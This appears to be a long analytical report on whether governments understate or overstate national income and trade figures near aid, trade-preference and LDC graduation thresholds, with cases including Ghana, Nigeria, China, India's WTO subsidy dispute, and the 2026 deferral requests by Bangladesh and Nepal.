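### Intent, responsibility and cases far from the cutoff

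A density test uses only the final income figure, so it cannot show who may have lowered that figure or why. A minister may have pressed for a low estimate, or a statistician may have picked the lower of two defensible ones. World Bank staff may have adjusted the accounts downward, perhaps so that a client country could keep its loans. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need internal documents, witnesses or the working files behind the estimates.

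The test can't establish intent. Even a convincing break at the cutoff would show only that something connected with the cutoff had influenced the figures, not whether anyone believed them to be false.

The test can rarely detect understated income in countries far from the cutoff. If a country with a true income of $1,600 reported $1,000, one observation would move from far above the cutoff to well below it, leaving the density at the cutoff unchanged. A country at $900 that used an outdated method to hide part of its growth would also go unnoticed until its true income passed the cutoff. Detecting these cases requires an outside measure of income, such as satellite readings of light at night.

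The numbers on the two sides of the cutoff may also look normal if some governments near it inflate their income to impress lenders while others understate it to keep their aid, because the two effects can cancel out.

Nobody seems to have repeated either group's tests with newer data since 2017. Later studies have tended to assume that countries do not control which side of the cutoff they are on. LISER's 2025 policy brief, for example, attributes the difference between countries just above and just below the cutoff largely to small, often almost random economic fluctuations. The research behind the brief compares political conflict in the two sets of countries. If some aid-dependent governments managed their figures to stay below the cutoff, such comparisons could confuse the effects of aid with the characteristics of those governments.

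A new study could use well over a decade of additional data and a better version of the density test. Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik refined the test in 2019, according to the online statistics guide *Specification Checks*.

An even more useful test would follow each country's income figure from its first publication through its later revisions, and check whether upward revisions are larger just below the cutoff than among equally aid-dependent countries further below it. Researchers could do this with the two versions of the data that Kerner and colleagues have already assembled.

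## Independent checks that find overstated income

Satellites record how much light each country gives off at night. Governments can't alter these readings as they can their national accounts, so economists use them as a separate measure of growth. The comparison mostly reveals exaggeration by authoritarian governments, which report more growth than the readings would predict. Among poor countries, though, the exaggeration seems to begin only after they have become too rich to qualify for IDA aid.

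The best-known study, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022), compared night-time light with official GDP in 184 countries between 1992 and 2013, and estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 percent. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute gives the example of a government that reports true growth of 2 percent as 2.7 percent. After 20 years at those rates, reported GDP would be about 15 percent too high.

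### How the light measure works

As an economy grows, people build houses, factories and streetlights, and the country becomes brighter. Economists describe this relationship with an elasticity, here the percentage by which reported GDP rises when light increases by 1 percent. Across all countries it is about 0.28, so a country whose light grows by 10 percent typically reports roughly 2.8 percent more GDP.

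If all governments reported honestly, the elasticity should not depend on how democratic a country is. Martinez tested this with a regression, which he set out in an earlier version of the study, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2018), covering 179 countries up to 2008:

ln(GDP) = country + year + φ₀ ln(light) + φ₁F + φ₂F² + φ₃(ln(light) × F)

F is a country's score on Freedom House's index of political rights and civil liberties, rescaled to run from 0 (freest) to 6 (least free). The country term removes permanent differences between countries, and the year term removes changes common to all of them. The elasticity in the freest countries is φ₀, and each additional point of F raises it by φ₃.

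Martinez estimated that the elasticity of reported GDP to night-time light is 0.238 in the freest countries (φ₀) and rises by 0.012 with each point towards autocracy (φ₃). Dividing 0.012 by 0.238 gives 0.05, so each point inflates reported growth by about 5 percent. In the least free countries, six points away, the elasticity is 0.238 + 6 × 0.012, or 0.31, which is 1.3 times the figure for the freest.

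The estimated exaggeration depends on how countries are grouped. When Martinez used Freedom House's three broad classes, the "not free" countries exaggerated growth by only 11 percent on average. When he estimated each score separately, the least free countries exaggerated it by 39 percent. Most of the exaggeration therefore comes from the most repressive governments. In *Satellites Shed Light on Dictators' Lies About Economic Growth* (Ridgwell, 2022), a Voice of America report, Martinez also puts the difference between stable democracies and the more authoritarian regimes at 30 to 35 percent.

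All these estimates are relative to democracies, so the method would not detect it if every government inflated its growth by a tenth. It would also miss a country that reported its income 5 percent too low every year, because the country term absorbs any constant error.

### What changes when a country loses aid

Martinez also looked separately at the low-income countries that could borrow from IDA at the start of his period. While they stayed below the IDA cutoff, he found no sign that autocracies exaggerated growth more than democracies did. The difference appeared only after countries crossed it. With the coefficients above, a 10 percent rise in light would go with growth of about 2.4 percent in every eligible country. After crossing, a highly authoritarian country would report about 3.1 percent for the same rise in light. (These numbers only illustrate the pattern, since they come from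 the full sample.)

The published version appears to retain the finding. Its abstract no longer mentions aid and refers only to stronger incentives to exaggerate, but Martinez repeated the result to Ridgwell in October 2022, the month of publication. An Economist article about the 2022 paper, reposted in beSpacific's *Visualizing Economic Growth in Dictatorships*, also reports it.

The result fits the idea that aid discourages governments from looking rich. A dictator below the cutoff would like to announce fast growth, but each increase in reported income brings the country closer to losing cheap loans. Once the country has crossed the cutoff, reporting more growth puts much less aid at risk, so the government can claim fast growth more freely.

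But a government that stops exaggerating its growth is not understating it. Suppose an economy grows by 4 percent and its government would normally claim 5.4 percent. If the government reports 4 percent to protect its aid, the threat of graduation has made its statistics more accurate. To show understatement, Martinez would have needed to find reported growth below what the night lights implied, but he found only that the usual exaggeration was absent.

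In a simpler regression without the interaction between light and F, Martinez found that more autocratic countries reported less GDP for a given amount of light. He assumes that autocracies never understate their growth, so he attributes the shortfall to slower true growth or to light capturing their growth better. That assumption is reasonable for autocracies in general, but it can't be used to settle whether an aid recipient near the cutoff understates. The shortfall isn't evidence of understating either, because it mostly disappeared when he added the interaction.

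The aid result also has other possible explanations. Countries that exaggerate growth reach the cutoff sooner, so the group above it may contain more habitual exaggerators. Lenders may scrutinise a country's accounts more closely while it depends on their loans. Some countries also keep borrowing from IDA for years after crossing the cutoff, so their incentives change more gradually than a before-and-after comparison assumes. It would help to know whether individual autocracies began to exaggerate after crossing, and whether they did so as soon as their income passed the cutoff or when their aid fell.

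A government may be able to exaggerate its growth and still remain eligible. Growth figures normally exclude inflation, whereas IDA uses income in current dollars. If the value of a country's output rises by 10 percent while prices rise by 8 percent, real growth is 1.9 percent. By reporting inflation of 7.3 percent instead, the government can claim 2.5 percent growth without changing the reported value of its output. The lower inflation figure would raise its dollar income slightly through the Atlas method, by about 0.7 percent if the government did this every year. So even clear evidence that a government exaggerated its growth does not rule out a wish to keep measured income low.

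### Objections to the light measure

The most serious objection is that economies under authoritarian governments may grow in ways that produce less light. An oil field or a farm can double its output without many new lamps, and heavy military spending may add to GDP without making cities brighter. Martinez checked whether the result could be explained by differences in economic structure, urbanisation, access to electricity, poverty at the start of the period or weak statistical offices, and none of them explained it.

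Alvarez, Geloso and Scheck (2024) defend his figures on similar grounds in *Revisiting the relationship between economic freedom and development*. They report that his results changed little when he let the elasticity vary with oil production, and that his main correction is near the low end of his estimated range. But they use the corrected figures in their own research, so their paper is not an independent replication.

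When Martinez relies only on countries whose political system changed, the estimated exaggeration of growth by a country in the least free category falls from 39 percent to 22 percent, and the result is significant only at the 10 percent level. I would trust this comparison most, because a country is more like its own past than like another country, but few countries move far enough along the freedom scale to make the estimate precise.

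Martinez's best answer to the objections is that governments exaggerate more when they have more motive and opportunity. The exaggeration is larger in the year before an election and in years of weak growth. It appears in government spending and investment, for which the state supplies most of the data, but not in exports, imports or private consumption, which can be checked against trade partners' records or household surveys. If some peculiarity of authoritarian economies weakened the link between light and growth, it would not obviously produce this pattern.

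He found no exaggeration among countries that subscribe to the International Monetary Fund's Special Data Dissemination Standard, which sets data-quality rules for states that want to borrow on international markets. The strict rules may keep governments from exaggerating, but countries with good statistics may also be more willing to join.

Light is much less useful for judging a single country, because the official figures are themselves unstable. Goes, a researcher at Colorado State University, notes that between 2005 and 2020 the World Bank's main database gave four different values for Equatorial Guinea's growth in 2000, ranging from 1.47 to 18.2 percent. Some changes have mundane causes. According to *Discrepancies*, a study of why growth databases disagree, the Bank sometimes enters a forecast where an official estimate is missing, and the forecast can stay there if there is no clear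 procedure for replacing it. Averages across 184 countries can still reveal a bias, but a gap between 2 and 2.7 percent would not prove that one government overstated its growth.

Even when a state does overstate its income, its leaders may not have ordered it. Alvarez and colleagues point out that Chinese local officials must meet growth targets to win promotion, and that they falsify figures or artificially boost output to reach them. A central government can then publish an inflated total that it did not plan and may not know how to correct.

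The exaggeration that Martinez found remains after figures are revised, but Kerner and colleagues found signs of understating among aid-dependent countries only in figures as first published. Martinez mainly used revised data, so his study could easily have missed understatements that statisticians later corrected.

### Ghana, Nigeria and the states that refused LDC status

Some governments have published much higher income figures even though this endangered their access to aid. Ghana replaced an outdated base year in its national accounts in 2010, which raised its measured GDP by 60 percent. Nigeria did the same in April 2014, raising its measured GDP for 2013 by 89 percent and overtaking South Africa as Africa's largest economy. *How much should we trust developing country GDP?* gives both figures.

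Statisticians call this rebasing. They update prices and industry weights, and usually add businesses that the old method missed, such as mobile phone companies. The economy itself doesn't change when the new figures are published. If those figures are right, Ghana's old accounts missed about 38 percent of its GDP and Nigeria's about 47 percent. These errors are far larger than any that Kerner and colleagues or Martinez attribute to manipulation.

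Because of the new figures, the World Bank moved Ghana from its low-income to its lower-middle-income group in 2011, and Ghana's income per head also passed IDA's cutoff. Ghana continued to borrow from IDA, though on harder terms. Nigeria was already in the lower-middle-income group, so its larger revision did not change its classification, and it has also kept access to IDA. Both governments could expect to lose only some of their aid, and to lose it slowly.

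They also stood to gain from a larger GDP, because it lowers the ratio of debt to GDP, which lenders watch. If a country owes 40 percent of its GDP and then finds that its economy is 60 percent larger, the ratio drops to 25 percent. Ghana had begun selling bonds to international investors in 2007 and was about to start producing oil at its first large offshore field. For Nigeria, overtaking South Africa promoted the country to investors and was a political success at home.

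In Ghana and Nigeria, the wish to look poor was not strong enough to stop the rebasing once it was ready. That does not show that the governments had been honest before. Ghana had used 1993 as its base year for well over a decade and Nigeria had used 1990 for even longer, so both benefited for years from figures that made them look poorer, whether or not they delayed on purpose.

Ghana had also refused to join the least developed country (LDC) category in the 1990s. Papua New Guinea and Zimbabwe refused from 2006 onwards, and the objections included doubts about the UN committee's data. These governments objected to figures that made them look too poor, the opposite of the complaint that a country approaching graduation may make.

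Ghana and Papua New Guinea lost less by refusing LDC status than it might seem. Ghana could still borrow from IDA without it. Both countries also had preferential access to the European market as former colonies, so LDC preferences would have added less for them than for countries without such access. Zimbabwe's refusal is harder to explain this way. It repeatedly declined LDC status even though it was behind on its World Bank debts and could not get new IDA loans. Its government seems to have cared more about the embarrassment of the label than about the benefits, or to have expected little from them.

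### China and Bangladesh

China has claimed fast growth while resisting an estimate that made its economy look big. The estimate came from the International Comparison Program, which the World Bank coordinates and which compares the prices of the same goods across countries so that economists can adjust for differences in what a dollar buys. The results for 2011, which the Bank published in 2014, put China's economy at about 87 percent of the size of the American one, compared with less than half at market exchange rates. China's National Bureau of Statistics objected to parts of the method and declined to endorse the results as official statistics.

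The bureau gave technical reasons, and comparing prices across a country as varied as China is difficult. But a government that negotiates as a developing country has reason to dislike headlines about becoming the world's largest economy, since other states can use them to demand deeper cuts in emissions or fewer trade privileges. The direct loss would have been small, because IDA had already graduated China and neither the DAC list nor the World Bank's income groups use these price comparisons. A larger figure would even have helped China slightly at the International Monetary Fund, whose formula for voting shares gives it some weight.

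At home, the incentives favor overstating growth instead. In the 2018 version of his study, Martinez estimates that China's GDP grew about two and a half times between 1992 and 2008, whereas the official figures imply that it more than tripled. Ridgwell also cites a 2019 Brookings Institution report which found that China had overstated growth by about 2 percentage points a year, so its economy was 12 percent smaller than the official figures showed. But Martinez lists several researchers who found no manipulation of the growth figures or thought they might be too low.

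Chinese leaders can, without contradiction, claim rapid progress to their own citizens and to investors while telling foreign negotiators that the average citizen is still poor. A false growth rate supports the first claim, but the government can support the second without false figures by disputing a price comparison or citing income per head instead of total income.

In December 2024, a committee of economists reported that earlier governments in Bangladesh had inflated growth and export figures. The interim government that took power that August, after protests ended Sheikh Hasina's 15 years as prime minister, had asked the committee for a white paper on the economy. In July, the central bank had already revised exports for the first ten months of the financial year down by nearly $14 billion, partly because officials had counted some goods twice.

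If the white paper is right, Bangladesh overstated its economy as it approached graduation from the LDC category, even though its exporters had a great deal to lose from graduating. The overstatement probably did not decide whether it qualified. At the 2018 review, its income per head was $1,274 and the threshold was $1,230, so an overstatement of less than 4 percent could have lifted it above the threshold, but it also met the other two criteria.

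A new government has a reason to find inflated figures, because they discredit its predecessor and make its own record look better. The downward revision of exports is more convincing because the central bank made it under the old government. The motive to misstate figures also changed with the political situation, because Hasina's government presented graduation as an achievement and the country later asked to postpone it to 2029.

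### Which motive wins, and when

For most governments in most years, the wish to look successful is probably stronger than the wish to look poor enough for aid. Governments everywhere want to look successful, whereas only a few dozen countries are close enough to an aid threshold for a small understatement to matter. There is also stronger evidence of overstatement. Martinez found a broad pattern of it in revised data, and it was largest where governments had the most reason and opportunity to exaggerate. The signs of understatement come from a smaller group of aid-dependent countries and depend partly on a few of them.

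The incentives to overstate and understate income are most evenly matched for a poor government that relies on aid, can't borrow much from private lenders and expects its income to pass a cutoff within a few years. Such a government may exaggerate less, postpone a revision or, in a few cases, understate its income. An approaching election or a year of weak growth makes these options less attractive, because voters and political allies see the growth rate long before the country loses any aid.

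The motive to understate income can also weaken before a country crosses the threshold. Once a government can use a higher GDP figure to sell bonds or attract investors, it has a reason to publish the revision it has been delaying, as Ghana did. Income thresholds are therefore unusual in that the figure that ends a state's aid is also the one its leaders most want to boast about. Governments lack this incentive to report higher figures when a regime uses an indicator that wins no votes and attracts no investors, such as consumption of a regulated chemical.

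## Trade records and disputes at the limits of special treatment

A country's exports appear in its customers' import records, so a government can't hide them by understating its trade figures. The United States used its own customs data to decide when a developing country exported too much of a product to keep a tariff exemption. The WTO uses two tests to limit export subsidies, one based on income and one on world market share. Exporters near such a limit can hold back shipments, and their governments can argue over the rules, but falsifying trade figures would rarely help.

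### Limits on duty-free exports to the United States

The US Generalized System of Preferences (GSP) let certain products from developing countries enter the United States tariff-free. Congress first authorised it in 1974 and last extended it to the end of 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Generalized System of Preferences (GSP)*.

The programme appears to have been out of force ever since. The US Trade Representative's *GSP Expiration* (2021) confirmed that ordinary tariffs again applied to these imports. In *Revitalizing and Renewing GSP, AGOA and Other Trade Preference Programs*, Lincicome (2024) told a Senate committee that the programme had expired more than three years earlier, and there is no sign that Congress has revived it since. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed bills to renew preferences for African countries and Haiti, according to Braumiller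 Law Group's *Hot Topics in International Trade* (2026), but those are separate programmes.

While GSP was running, a country could lose the exemption for one product and keep it for the rest. This happened if US imports of the product from that country passed either of two "competitive need limits" in a calendar year:

- a dollar value, which was $180 million in 2017 and rose by $5 million a year
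- half of all US imports of the product.

The exemption for that product ended the following year. *Export Competitiveness of Developing Countries and US Trade Policy*, a study of these exclusions, gives the example of Indian gold necklaces and neck chains, which lost their exemption in 2008.

A country could pass the second limit without selling more. Suppose it supplied $40 million of the $90 million in US imports of a product, a share of 44 percent. If a rival's sales then fell by $15 million, the country's share would rise to 53 percent. Staying below the limits made a product safer but did not guarantee its exemption. The administration could also end the exemption for a competitive product at its own discretion, according to *U.S. Generalized System of Preferences*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

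American customs officials compiled the figures from importers' declarations, and the exporting government took no part. An importing company could commit customs fraud by declaring a false value or country of origin, but many companies would have to do so to change a national total of nearly $200 million.

### Holding back, splitting and asking for a waiver

Actually holding back exports could cost little. Suppose a country's exporters were on course to sell $200 million of a product in 2020, when the dollar limit was $195 million and the ordinary tariff was 5 percent. If they had to absorb the tariff, crossing the limit would cost them about $10 million a year at that level of sales. They could avoid this by delaying shipments worth just over $5 million until January. Even if they gave up those sales altogether, they would lose only about $500,000 at a profit margin of 10 percent.

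But the exporters would have to cooperate. A company with 2 percent of these sales would pay only $200,000 of the tariff, and it couldn't bring the total below the limit even if it stopped exporting. It might do best to keep shipping and hope that others held back. Exporters are therefore more likely to limit their sales where a few large companies dominate the trade, or where a government or trade association can assign quotas.

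Staying under the limit also costs exporters more as their exports grow. If sales would otherwise rise by 10 percent to $220 million the next year, while the limit rose to $200 million, the exporters would have to give up $20 million of sales instead of $5 million.

A country could also split a product across lines of the US tariff schedule to stay under the limits without reducing exports, because the limits applied to each line separately. If one line covered two versions of a product, with sales of $120 million and $90 million, the total would exceed the dollar limit, but each version would be well below it on a separate line. A company could redesign some of its goods so that they belonged on another line, or its government could ask the United States to divide the existing one. But splitting a line could put a country over the 50 percent limit, since one with 40 percent of the imports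 on a broad line might have 60 percent on one of the narrower lines.

A government could also ask for a waiver, which, like a deferral, let a product keep its exemption above the limit. The United States exempted the poorest beneficiaries from both limits, so they did not need waivers.

### What happened to exports at the limit

Nobody seems to have tested whether exports bunched just below the dollar limit. Researchers would have far more data than for income thresholds, because each pair of country and product supplies an observation every year. Indian exporters claimed exemptions for 1,778 products and Armenian exporters for only 34, according to *Export Competitiveness of Developing Countries and US Trade Policy*.

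Such a test would have to leave out products that had already lost their exemption, because the tariff may have pushed their sales below the limit, which would look like restraint. The poorest beneficiaries would make a useful comparison group, because the limits did not apply to them and their exporters had no reason to hold back sales. A jump in shipments each January would be further evidence that exporters were delaying sales to stay below the limit.

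The evidence is better on what happened after a product lost its exemption. *Export Competitiveness of Developing Countries and U.S. Trade Policy* used differences in when countries lost exemptions, and found that imports from the excluded countries fell substantially, both in value and as a share of US imports from all sources. Many of these exporters evidently still needed help, although American officials described them as "super competitive" and no longer in need of it.

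Because market share fell, a general decline in American demand cannot be the whole explanation. But countries are more likely to cross a limit when their sales are unusually high, so some would have sold less the next year even without a tariff.

European data suggest a much smaller loss. *Impact of Losing Preferential Status* examined a reform of the EU's preference scheme that removed whole countries. The value of those countries' eligible exports fell by about 1.6 percent relative to exports from countries that stayed in the scheme. This estimate covers all eligible products, whether or not exporters had used the preference, whereas the American limits applied to products that a country was already selling in large amounts. A government may therefore have a strong reason to protect one product even when the average effect of graduation gives it little reason to worry.

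### Two tests for export subsidies

The WTO's subsidies agreement bans subsidies that companies receive on condition that they export. When it took effect in 1995, it exempted developing countries on different terms:

- LDCs are exempt for as long as the UN keeps them in that category.
- Twenty named countries, including India, were exempt until their gross national product (GNP) per head, now called GNI per capita, reached $1,000.
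- Other developing countries had eight years to phase out their export subsidies.

In 2001, trade ministers made the income test more precise. A country graduates once its income per head has been at least $1,000, in constant 1990 dollars, for three consecutive years. The WTO's secretariat publishes the figures every year. India was above the threshold in the three-year periods 2013–2015 and 2014–2016, according to *India – Export Related Measures* (2019), the WTO panel report on its later dispute with the United States.

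Using constant dollars changes what a government would have to misreport to stay below the threshold. Statisticians normally calculate constant-dollar figures by taking the base year's exchange rate and adding real growth. A fall in the rupee would therefore not help keep India below the threshold, and exaggerating growth would bring graduation closer. IDA's test, by contrast, uses current dollars.

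The second test applies to individual products. A developing country becomes "export competitive" in a product when it holds at least 3.25 percent of world trade in that product for two consecutive years. It must then phase out its export subsidies for the product, normally over two years, though the LDCs and the twenty named countries have eight.

A country that passes 3.25 percent may notify the WTO. If it doesn't, any other member can ask the secretariat to calculate its share, so staying silent works only until a competitor asks. Understating exports would not help much then either, because trading partners have their own records of what they bought.

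What counts as one product is more open to argument. The agreement defines a product as a "section heading" of the Harmonized System, the international classification of traded goods, but the system's sections are much broader than its headings. It has 21 sections, including one for textiles and clothing of every kind, and more than 1,200 headings, including one that covers little more than T-shirts and vests.

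The choice of definition can decide whether a country passes the test. A country might sell $3 billion of the $50 billion of T-shirts traded worldwide, and $15 billion of the $750 billion of other textiles and clothing. It would then have 6 percent of the trade in T-shirts but only 2.25 percent of the trade in the whole section. It would have to phase out its T-shirt subsidies under the narrow definition but could keep all its subsidies under the broad one. A country with 4 percent of the trade in the whole section would lose its subsidies under the broad definition, even for carpets if it supplied only 1 percent of those.

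### India's claim to eight more years

In March 2018 the United States complained to the WTO about India's export subsidies (DS541). Regulating for Globalization's *Developing Countries and Export Subsidies* (2019) lists the five programmes it challenged, which included support for export-only factories and for companies in special economic zones. India agreed that its income had passed the threshold and that it had graduated in 2017, so the dispute was about what should happen after graduation.

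The agreement makes a graduating country subject to the rule for other developing countries, which had eight years to phase out their subsidies. India argued that its own eight years began when it graduated, so it could keep its subsidies until 2025. The United States replied that the eight years began when the agreement took effect, so the period had ended for every country on 1 January 2003, long before India graduated.

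India's best argument was that the rule was unfair. In 1995, developing countries with incomes already above $1,000 received eight years to adjust. India was poorer then, yet would receive no time after crossing the same threshold. Egypt and Sri Lanka, also among the twenty named countries, supported India. Brazil, Canada, the European Union, Japan and Thailand agreed with the United States.

The panel ruled against India in October 2019. It relied mainly on the text, which gives "eight years from the date of entry into force of the WTO Agreement". India did not dispute the ordinary meaning of those words, but argued that they conflicted with other parts of the agreement. The panel rejected its main objections:

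- India argued that sending a graduating country to an expired rule would make the instruction pointless. The panel replied that the instruction determines which rule applies and does not change its content. A country that graduated before 2003 could still use whatever remained of the eight years.
- India argued that the poorest countries would be worse off than richer ones. The panel answered that the named countries could keep their subsidies for as long as their incomes stayed low, with no duty to phase them out in the meantime.
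- India pointed to the eight years that a named country has for an export-competitive product. It would be strange, India said, to end all other subsidies immediately while allowing eight years for the most successful products. The panel held that a graduated country no longer belongs to the group with that right, so all its export subsidies must end.

The panel also said that graduation was not a surprise, because a country must first spend three years above the threshold. By 2017, India had been exempt for 22 years. These points weaken the complaint about fairness but do not fully answer it, because a government that expects eight years to adjust will prepare differently from one that expects none.

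In 2011, India had joined Bolivia, Egypt, Honduras and Sri Lanka in proposing a footnote that would have started the eight years at graduation. The proposal did not help India's case, because the footnote was unnecessary if the agreement already meant this, although India could say that it only wanted to clarify the text. The panel gave the proposal no weight for either side, because members never adopted it and it showed only what its sponsors wanted.

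The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *India-Export-Related Measures* (2019) defends the ruling, arguing that the panel enforced what members had agreed, including the time limit. But the panel's literal reading gives the remaining named countries a stronger motive to delay graduation. A country that crosses the threshold loses its subsidies all at once, whereas India's reading would have let it keep them for eight more years. A single year below $1,000 could postpone the loss by restarting the three-year count, though nothing in the dispute suggests that India tried this.

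India appealed on 19 November 2019, according to antidumping.vn's *Dispute Settlement DS541* (2018, with later updates). The WTO's Appellate Body never heard the appeal. It stopped functioning the next month because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members. *Leveling the Playing Field*, an academic analysis of the case, calls the American win a Pyrrhic victory because the unheard appeal kept the ruling from becoming binding.

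In June 2023 India and the United States agreed to end six WTO disputes, including DS541, as USTR announced. Deccan Herald's *India, US notify WTO about mutually resolving all six trade disputes* (2023) reports that they notified the WTO the following month. India thus went six years after graduation without a binding order to end its subsidies, only two years short of the eight it had claimed. At the start of 2021, however, it replaced one of its largest subsidy programmes, which had given exporters tradable credits for paying customs duties.

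### China's self-declared status

China declared itself a developing country when it joined the WTO, whose agreements do not legally define the term, as the Swedish trade adviser Hannes Lenk explains in *China renounces special and differential treatment as a developing country*. No income figure could end this status, so China had nothing to gain at the WTO from understating its income. The United States could only press China to give up the benefits of the status voluntarily, and their disagreement became an obstacle to reforming the organisation, according to Fortune (2025).

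In September 2025, Premier Li Qiang announced that China would not seek new special treatment in current or future WTO negotiations, according to China Daily's *China will not seek new special, differential treatment in WTO negotiations* (2025). The promise does not cover treatment China already has, and China kept its developing-country status. A Chinese official told reporters that China "will always be a developing country", according to AP's *China gives up developing-country benefits to boost WTO*. Because WTO members choose their own status, other states have to persuade them to give up the benefits or offer something in return. In 2019, Brazil agreed to begin forgoing special treatment in WTO negotiations in exchange for US support for its bid to join the OECD.

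## Requests to postpone graduation and disputes over the figures

Bangladesh accepted the figures that qualified it to leave the LDC category but still asked to postpone its graduation. In November 2025, its government told the UN that the country still met all three graduation criteria and was on track to leave a year later (Khatun, 2026, *Deferring Bangladesh's LDC graduation and the road ahead*). On 18 February 2026, a new government asked for three more years.

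### Bangladesh's request

The Committee for Development Policy, the expert committee that reviews the LDC list, found that Bangladesh was far past every threshold. LightCastle Partners' *Bangladesh’s LDC Graduation* (2026), a consultancy's account of the committee's assessment, gives the latest values:

| Criterion | Bangladesh | Needed to graduate |
|---|---|---|
| GNI per capita | $2,921 | $1,346 or more |
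| Human assets index | 79.4 | 66 or more |
| Vulnerability index | 23.7 | 32 or less |

Income would have to fall by more than half to drop below the graduation threshold. Even the inflated growth and export figures that the 2024 white paper described could hardly account for a gap that wide. Disputing the data would have been pointless, so the government argued that the country was not ready to graduate.

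The committee has a crisis procedure for such requests. According to The Daily Star's *UN panel sets up process to assess Bangladesh’s request*, it would ask whether "Bangladesh is in crisis" from causes that the government had not anticipated. The government pointed to nine shocks. The committee had already considered four of them in 2024 (the pandemic, the war in Ukraine, tighter global finance and the slow recovery of trade) and had concluded that Bangladesh needed no extra time. LightCastle Partners lists five developments that were new or had become worse:

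- conflict in the Middle East and the Red Sea
- the failure of WTO ministers to extend several exemptions for LDCs
- irregularities in Bangladesh's banks
- the change of government that followed the uprising of July 2024
- a shortage of money for the 1.09 million Rohingya refugees in the country.

Some of these events came too late to have prompted the request. War broke out in Iran on 28 February, ten days after Bangladesh applied, and the WTO ministers met in March. The war still strengthened the case for postponement, since Qatar supplies 78 percent of the liquefied natural gas that Bangladesh imports.

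The domestic problems were also serious. Economic growth had slowed from more than 7 percent a year to about 4 percent, and by March 2026 borrowers had stopped repaying nearly a third of bank loans. Keeping LDC status would not fix the banks, but a government that collects less than 7 percent of GDP in tax would struggle to rescue them if exports fell at the same time.

Bangladesh mainly stood to lose exports. The European Union buys about two-thirds of them and would have kept its market open for three years after graduation. Bangladesh could then have applied for a less generous EU scheme, which covers 66 percent of tariff lines, requires more local content and can exclude products that a country sells in very large amounts. Its clothing exports would probably be large enough to be excluded. LightCastle Partners cites a projection by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, that exports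 would fall by 28 percent under the EU's standard preferences and 32 percent without any. The government cited losses of $17.5 billion a year, according to the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington.

Those forecasts are much worse than the findings of a study of an earlier EU reform, in which eligible exports fell by about 1.6 percent after whole countries lost their preferences. Bangladesh has more to lose than most of those countries because clothing makes up 80 to 85 percent of its exports, according to Dhaka Courier, and rich countries charge high tariffs on clothing. But because of the EU's transition period, most of the damage would have begun in late 2029, not in November 2026.

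Exporters had lobbied for a delay throughout 2025. The interim government first leaned towards a delay, then decided against it. The Bangladesh Nationalist Party won the election in February 2026, and its government sent the request the day after it took office. The party had presumably already decided by then, since ministers can't have learned much from the ministries in one day.

The committee's answer was less favourable than the government suggested. On 2 June the government announced that the committee had taken a "positive position" on an extension to November 2029. Two days later The Financial Express' *UN CDP suggests shorter deferral* (2026) quoted the assessment. The committee noted that a three-year extension would match all five earlier ones, but thought a shorter one more suitable because Bangladesh met the criteria comfortably and a longer extension would delay the benefits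 of outgrowing its dependence on trade preferences.

The United Nations records that the committee considered an extension appropriate, provided that Bangladesh made significant progress on domestic reforms. The committee would have preferred one of less than three years. The newspaper overstated the committee's reservations when it concluded that the committee did not support the request.

On 29 October 2026, the General Assembly granted both Bangladesh and Nepal the full three years, moving their graduation to 24 November 2029. No state objected, and the EU spoke in favour. According to Ajker Patrika, the resolution noted the committee's view that a political transition is not a recognised ground for more time, but that Bangladesh's was complex enough to merit consideration. A future government that takes office shortly before graduation could cite this as a precedent.

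The committee has said it will not support another extension for Bangladesh. LightCastle Partners points out that the government faces no formal penalty if it fails to carry out the reforms. The committee also cannot bind the Assembly, which had just granted more time than the committee thought best.

### Nepal asks to stay and Laos leaves

On 15 May 2026, Nepal asked to postpone its graduation, according to the United Nations' *Nepal graduation status*. An official in the prime minister's office explained the request in The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal will seek delayed LDC graduation citing economic constraints* (2026). The government feared losing trade preferences and was worried about the effects of conflict in West Asia. It was also under pressure from Nepali businesses, and Bangladesh had already asked for a postponement. The official said Nepal needed at least two to two and a half years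 to prepare. Nepal asked for three years, the customary length.

Forecasts of the damage to Nepal also varied. According to The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal reports its unreadiness to graduate from least developed country club* (2026), the International Labour Organization warned that Nepal could lose around 132,000 jobs and nearly $1 billion within five years. The International Trade Centre, a joint agency of the UN and the WTO, estimated in 2022 that tariff changes would reduce Nepal's exports by 4.3 percent. UNCTAD projects a proportionally much larger loss for Bangladesh.

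One of Nepal's official reasons for seeking an extension was slow progress in its own preparations, according to The Hans India's *UN extends Nepal, Bangladesh’s LDC graduation preparatory period to 2029*. This reason is awkward because a government that neglects its preparations strengthens its case for more time. Rabi Shankar Sainju, a former trade secretary, told The Kathmandu Post that Nepal had failed to use the extra years it received after the pandemic, and that its transition strategy remained largely a government document. The UN committee seems to have shared the worry, since it tied its support to a clear plan with deadlines.

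At the 2024 review, Nepal's GNI per capita was $1,300, just below the $1,306 threshold, according to UN DESA's *Country profile* (2025) for Nepal. But Nepal met the other two criteria, so it qualified to graduate whatever its income. The government therefore had little reason to keep the figure under the threshold, and the near miss may be a coincidence. It would look suspicious if graduation depended on the income criterion.

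Laos, Bangladesh and Nepal were all due to graduate on 24 November 2026, and Laos did so, according to The Straits Times' *Laos ends 55 years on UN list of least developed countries*. At the 2024 review, Laos had met all three criteria, with an income of $2,503 per head and scores of 74.8 for human assets and 29.8 for vulnerability.

Laos could also have claimed to be in crisis. Its public debt stood at 87 percent of GDP in 2025, and interest took 16 percent of government spending, compared with 10 percent for health and education together. Higher fuel costs had hurt its businesses. But many Lao goods keep duty-free access to Asian markets under other agreements, so Laos stood to lose less than Bangladesh. The comparison suggests that expected trade losses influence who asks for a delay at least as much as economic distress does. However, three countries are too few to confirm this, and the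 Lao government had long treated graduation as a national goal.

### Earlier deferrals

The UN can delay a graduation at several stages. The expert committee can decline to recommend a state that meets the criteria. The Economic and Social Council can put off considering a recommendation. The General Assembly can allow more than the usual three years of preparation, or extend the preparation period after it has set a graduation date. The table draws mainly on UN-OHRLLS's *Graduation from LDC Category* (2024), a chronology from the UN office that supports LDCs.

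| State | Decision | Time added | Recorded reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maldives | Council, 2000–2004 | About 4 years | Re-examination of the recommendation | |
| | Assembly, 2005 | 3 years | Tsunami | Left in 2011 |
| Samoa | Assembly, 2010 | 3 years | Tsunami | Left in 2014 |
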